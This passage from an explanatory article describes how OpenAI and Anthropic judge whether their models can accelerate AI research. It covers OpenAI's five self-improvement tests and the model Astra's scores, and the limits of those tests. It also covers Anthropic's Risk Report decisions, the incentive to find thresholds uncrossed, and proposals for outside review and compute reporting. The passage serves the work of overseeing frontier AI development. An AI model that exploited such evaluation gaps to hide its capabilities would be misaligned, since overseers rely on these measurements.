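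Its judgement on self-improvement rests on five tests.

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments that took researchers hours or days to solve |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a chosen benchmark within five hours |
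| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems |

The debugging test is the most relevant to ordinary research. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give that threshold. The card does include numerical thresholds for its biology tests. If each bug counts equally, Astra was at most nine bugs short of the threshold for High. On NanoGPT, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success on a small training job doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a frontier-scale training run.

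OpenAI also warns that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more. The tests can therefore show that a model has reached a threshold but can't rule it out. OpenAI changes the tests as models improve. It introduced the current set with GPT-5.6 Sol because models were close to the maximum score on one older test, and another contained problems that they could not solve under the test conditions. Changing the tests keeps them informative about new models but makes it harder to follow progress over several years.

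The tests also measure how skilled the model is, while OpenAI defines High by how much the model helps researchers. OpenAI's logs contain evidence closer to that definition. Three days after publishing the card, the company announced it had built an automated research intern. An intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, so the announcement is compatible with the card. But a researcher who uses several intern-level agents all day might get as much help from them as from one good engineer, and none of the five tests measures this.

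### Who decides, and who can check

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that a model hasn't, it wouldn't have to commission the review most likely to catch the mistake.

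If Anthropic crossed the threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor was close to a similar model, its policy would also require it to delay development until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks. The prospect of a delay gives the company a reason to conclude in close cases that it hasn't crossed the threshold, even if everyone involved is honest.

Anthropic has some safeguards against this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management, can request an outside review at any time. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could object if the public version were misleading. Outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their criticism as long as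 they don't reveal confidential information.

People outside the labs can already check part of the claim about acceleration by testing released models on public benchmarks and fitting their own trend lines, as Epoch AI does. They could also see how much the result changes with a different baseline if Anthropic published the tests in its index, each model's score and the date its training ended.

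Outside reviewers can't check how much of an acceleration came from AI without much more information, including how many researchers the company had, how much compute went to experiments, and which improvements depended on agents. Even with these data, they would have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

Evaluators working inside the labs could learn more. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. When METR investigated Anthropic, it could examine unreleased models but couldn't publish much of its most informative evidence, and embedded evaluators would probably face the same limit. They would be more useful if they could choose what to examine and publish their own verdict on whether a lab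 had crossed the threshold, even when the evidence had to stay secret.

Standard reporting would make it easier to compare labs. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they have, how they distribute compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. They consider these figures relatively easy to collect. Recording how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more effort, but outside groups could help by building time-tracking software. Outside groups could also estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

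The distribution of compute would probably be the most useful of these measures for Anthropic's threshold, because it could show whether progress sped up after the company moved chips to capabilities research. A lab may not want competitors to see that figure, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. But a total could hide a sharp acceleration at one lab, so governments would need to see each lab's figures even if they published only the total.
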